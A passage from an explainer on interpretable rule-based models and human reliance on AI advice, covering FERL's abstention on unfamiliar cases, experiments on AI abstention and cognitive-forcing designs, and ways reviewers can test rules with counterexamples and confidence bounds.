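For example, a single rule might have training cases that were 80% survivors and 20% deaths. At strength 0.9, it assigns 0.72 to survival, 0.18 to death and 0.10 to "don't know", so FERL predicts survival. At strength 0.3, it assigns 0.24, 0.06 and 0.70, so FERL keeps both outcomes as candidates and abstains.

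Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared three sizes of FERL on 30 datasets. To test how FERL responds to unfamiliar cases, they removed one class from the training data and checked how many cases of that class it rejected. In this test they also measured how unusual each case was on the features that its path does not examine. They set the threshold so that FERL accepted 95% of familiar cases.

| Version | Average number of rules | Accuracy | Cases of an unseen class rejected |
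|---|---|---|---|
| **Compact** | 6 | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| **Medium** | 43 | 79.2% | 31.8% |
| **Deep** | 143 | 83.2% | 36.5% |

The deep version rejected slightly more of the unfamiliar cases than three specialised detectors did, but it still accepted nearly two thirds of them. It is also too large for most people to apply by hand. The six-rule version is readable, but it accepted about three quarters of the unfamiliar cases.

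FERL did much better with values far outside the training range, which it almost always ranked as less familiar than ordinary cases. In another test, the researchers added random noise to every feature until accuracy fell to about 50%. A standard method for producing sets of possible answers still gave about one class per case, and its sets contained the right answer only 55% of the time. FERL's sets contained it 77% of the time, but their average size grew from 1.4 classes to 4.1, which would clearly warn users but give them a vague answer.

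Abstaining on unfamiliar cases would not help with the red sticker. The sticker means something different in hospital B, but a patient with one looks just like a patient with a sticker in hospital A, so the rule would still apply at full strength.

Abstaining also affects how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes abstained. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the remaining advice, and tended to make others less likely to accept it. The advice was always appropriate and the abstentions were random, so the experiment isolates people's reaction to abstention. If a rule gave no answer on unfamiliar cases but was wrong about some familiar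 ones, the same reaction could lead users who consider themselves experts to accept more of its mistakes.

### Making readers think first

Other checks change what the reader does. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

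Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people, and the table shows how often they identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong: chose the right ingredient** | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| **AI wrong: followed the suggestion** | 64% | 48% | n/a |
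| **All meals: chose the right ingredient** | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong about a meal, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice too.

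The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The house-price experiments give some support for deciding first, since a visible formula did no significant harm when people made their own estimates before seeing the model.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance most but got the worst ratings. On average, people found them more complex, though the lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thought. They followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time with forcing instead of 77%, yet they trusted and liked these designs less. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but neither this drop nor the change in their ratings was statistically significant. A hospital that chose a design by staff preference might well reject the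 one that reduced overreliance most.

Later evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk. Thinking for longer may help only if people know something relevant to the decision. For example, a doctor who pauses for 30 seconds over an LDH cut-off of 365 still won't know that the cut-off doesn't suit the local patients.

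### Counterexamples and case counts

A reviewer can direct the extra thinking by searching for counterexamples. For each line of a rule, the reviewer looks for a case that meets its conditions but should get a different answer, rather than asking why the rule makes sense. For the Wuhan tree, one such case is a healthy person whose laboratory uses the LDH kit with the higher normal range. For the invented loan rule, one is an applicant with five years in the same job at a factory that is about to close. The reviewer can then check whether the records contain any such people.

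*Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. It tested changing an AI's behaviour according to how much a user trusted it. When people saw arguments against the AI's advice at times of high trust and arguments for it at times of low trust, they relied on the advice more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Forced pauses at times of high trust also helped. The system supplied the opposing arguments, but a reviewer of a rule has to find them, which takes more effort and knowledge. A reviewer who finds none may become more confident in the rule without good reason.

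The easiest check is to show how many cases support each rule, but readers may ignore the number, as they did with the film rules. Stating a system's uncertainty may not help either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists it as having no effect, and in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference.

A program could do the arithmetic for the reader by ranking rules by the lower limit of the 95% margin of error for their accuracy. A rule that was right in 19 of 20 cases has an accuracy of 95%, but a lower limit of about 76%. A rule that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases has an accuracy of 90% and a lower limit of about 88%, so it would rank higher because it is better supported. However, sound rules about small groups of patients would drop down the list. Like any figure from the training data, the lower limit also doesn't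 show how accurate a rule would be at another hospital.
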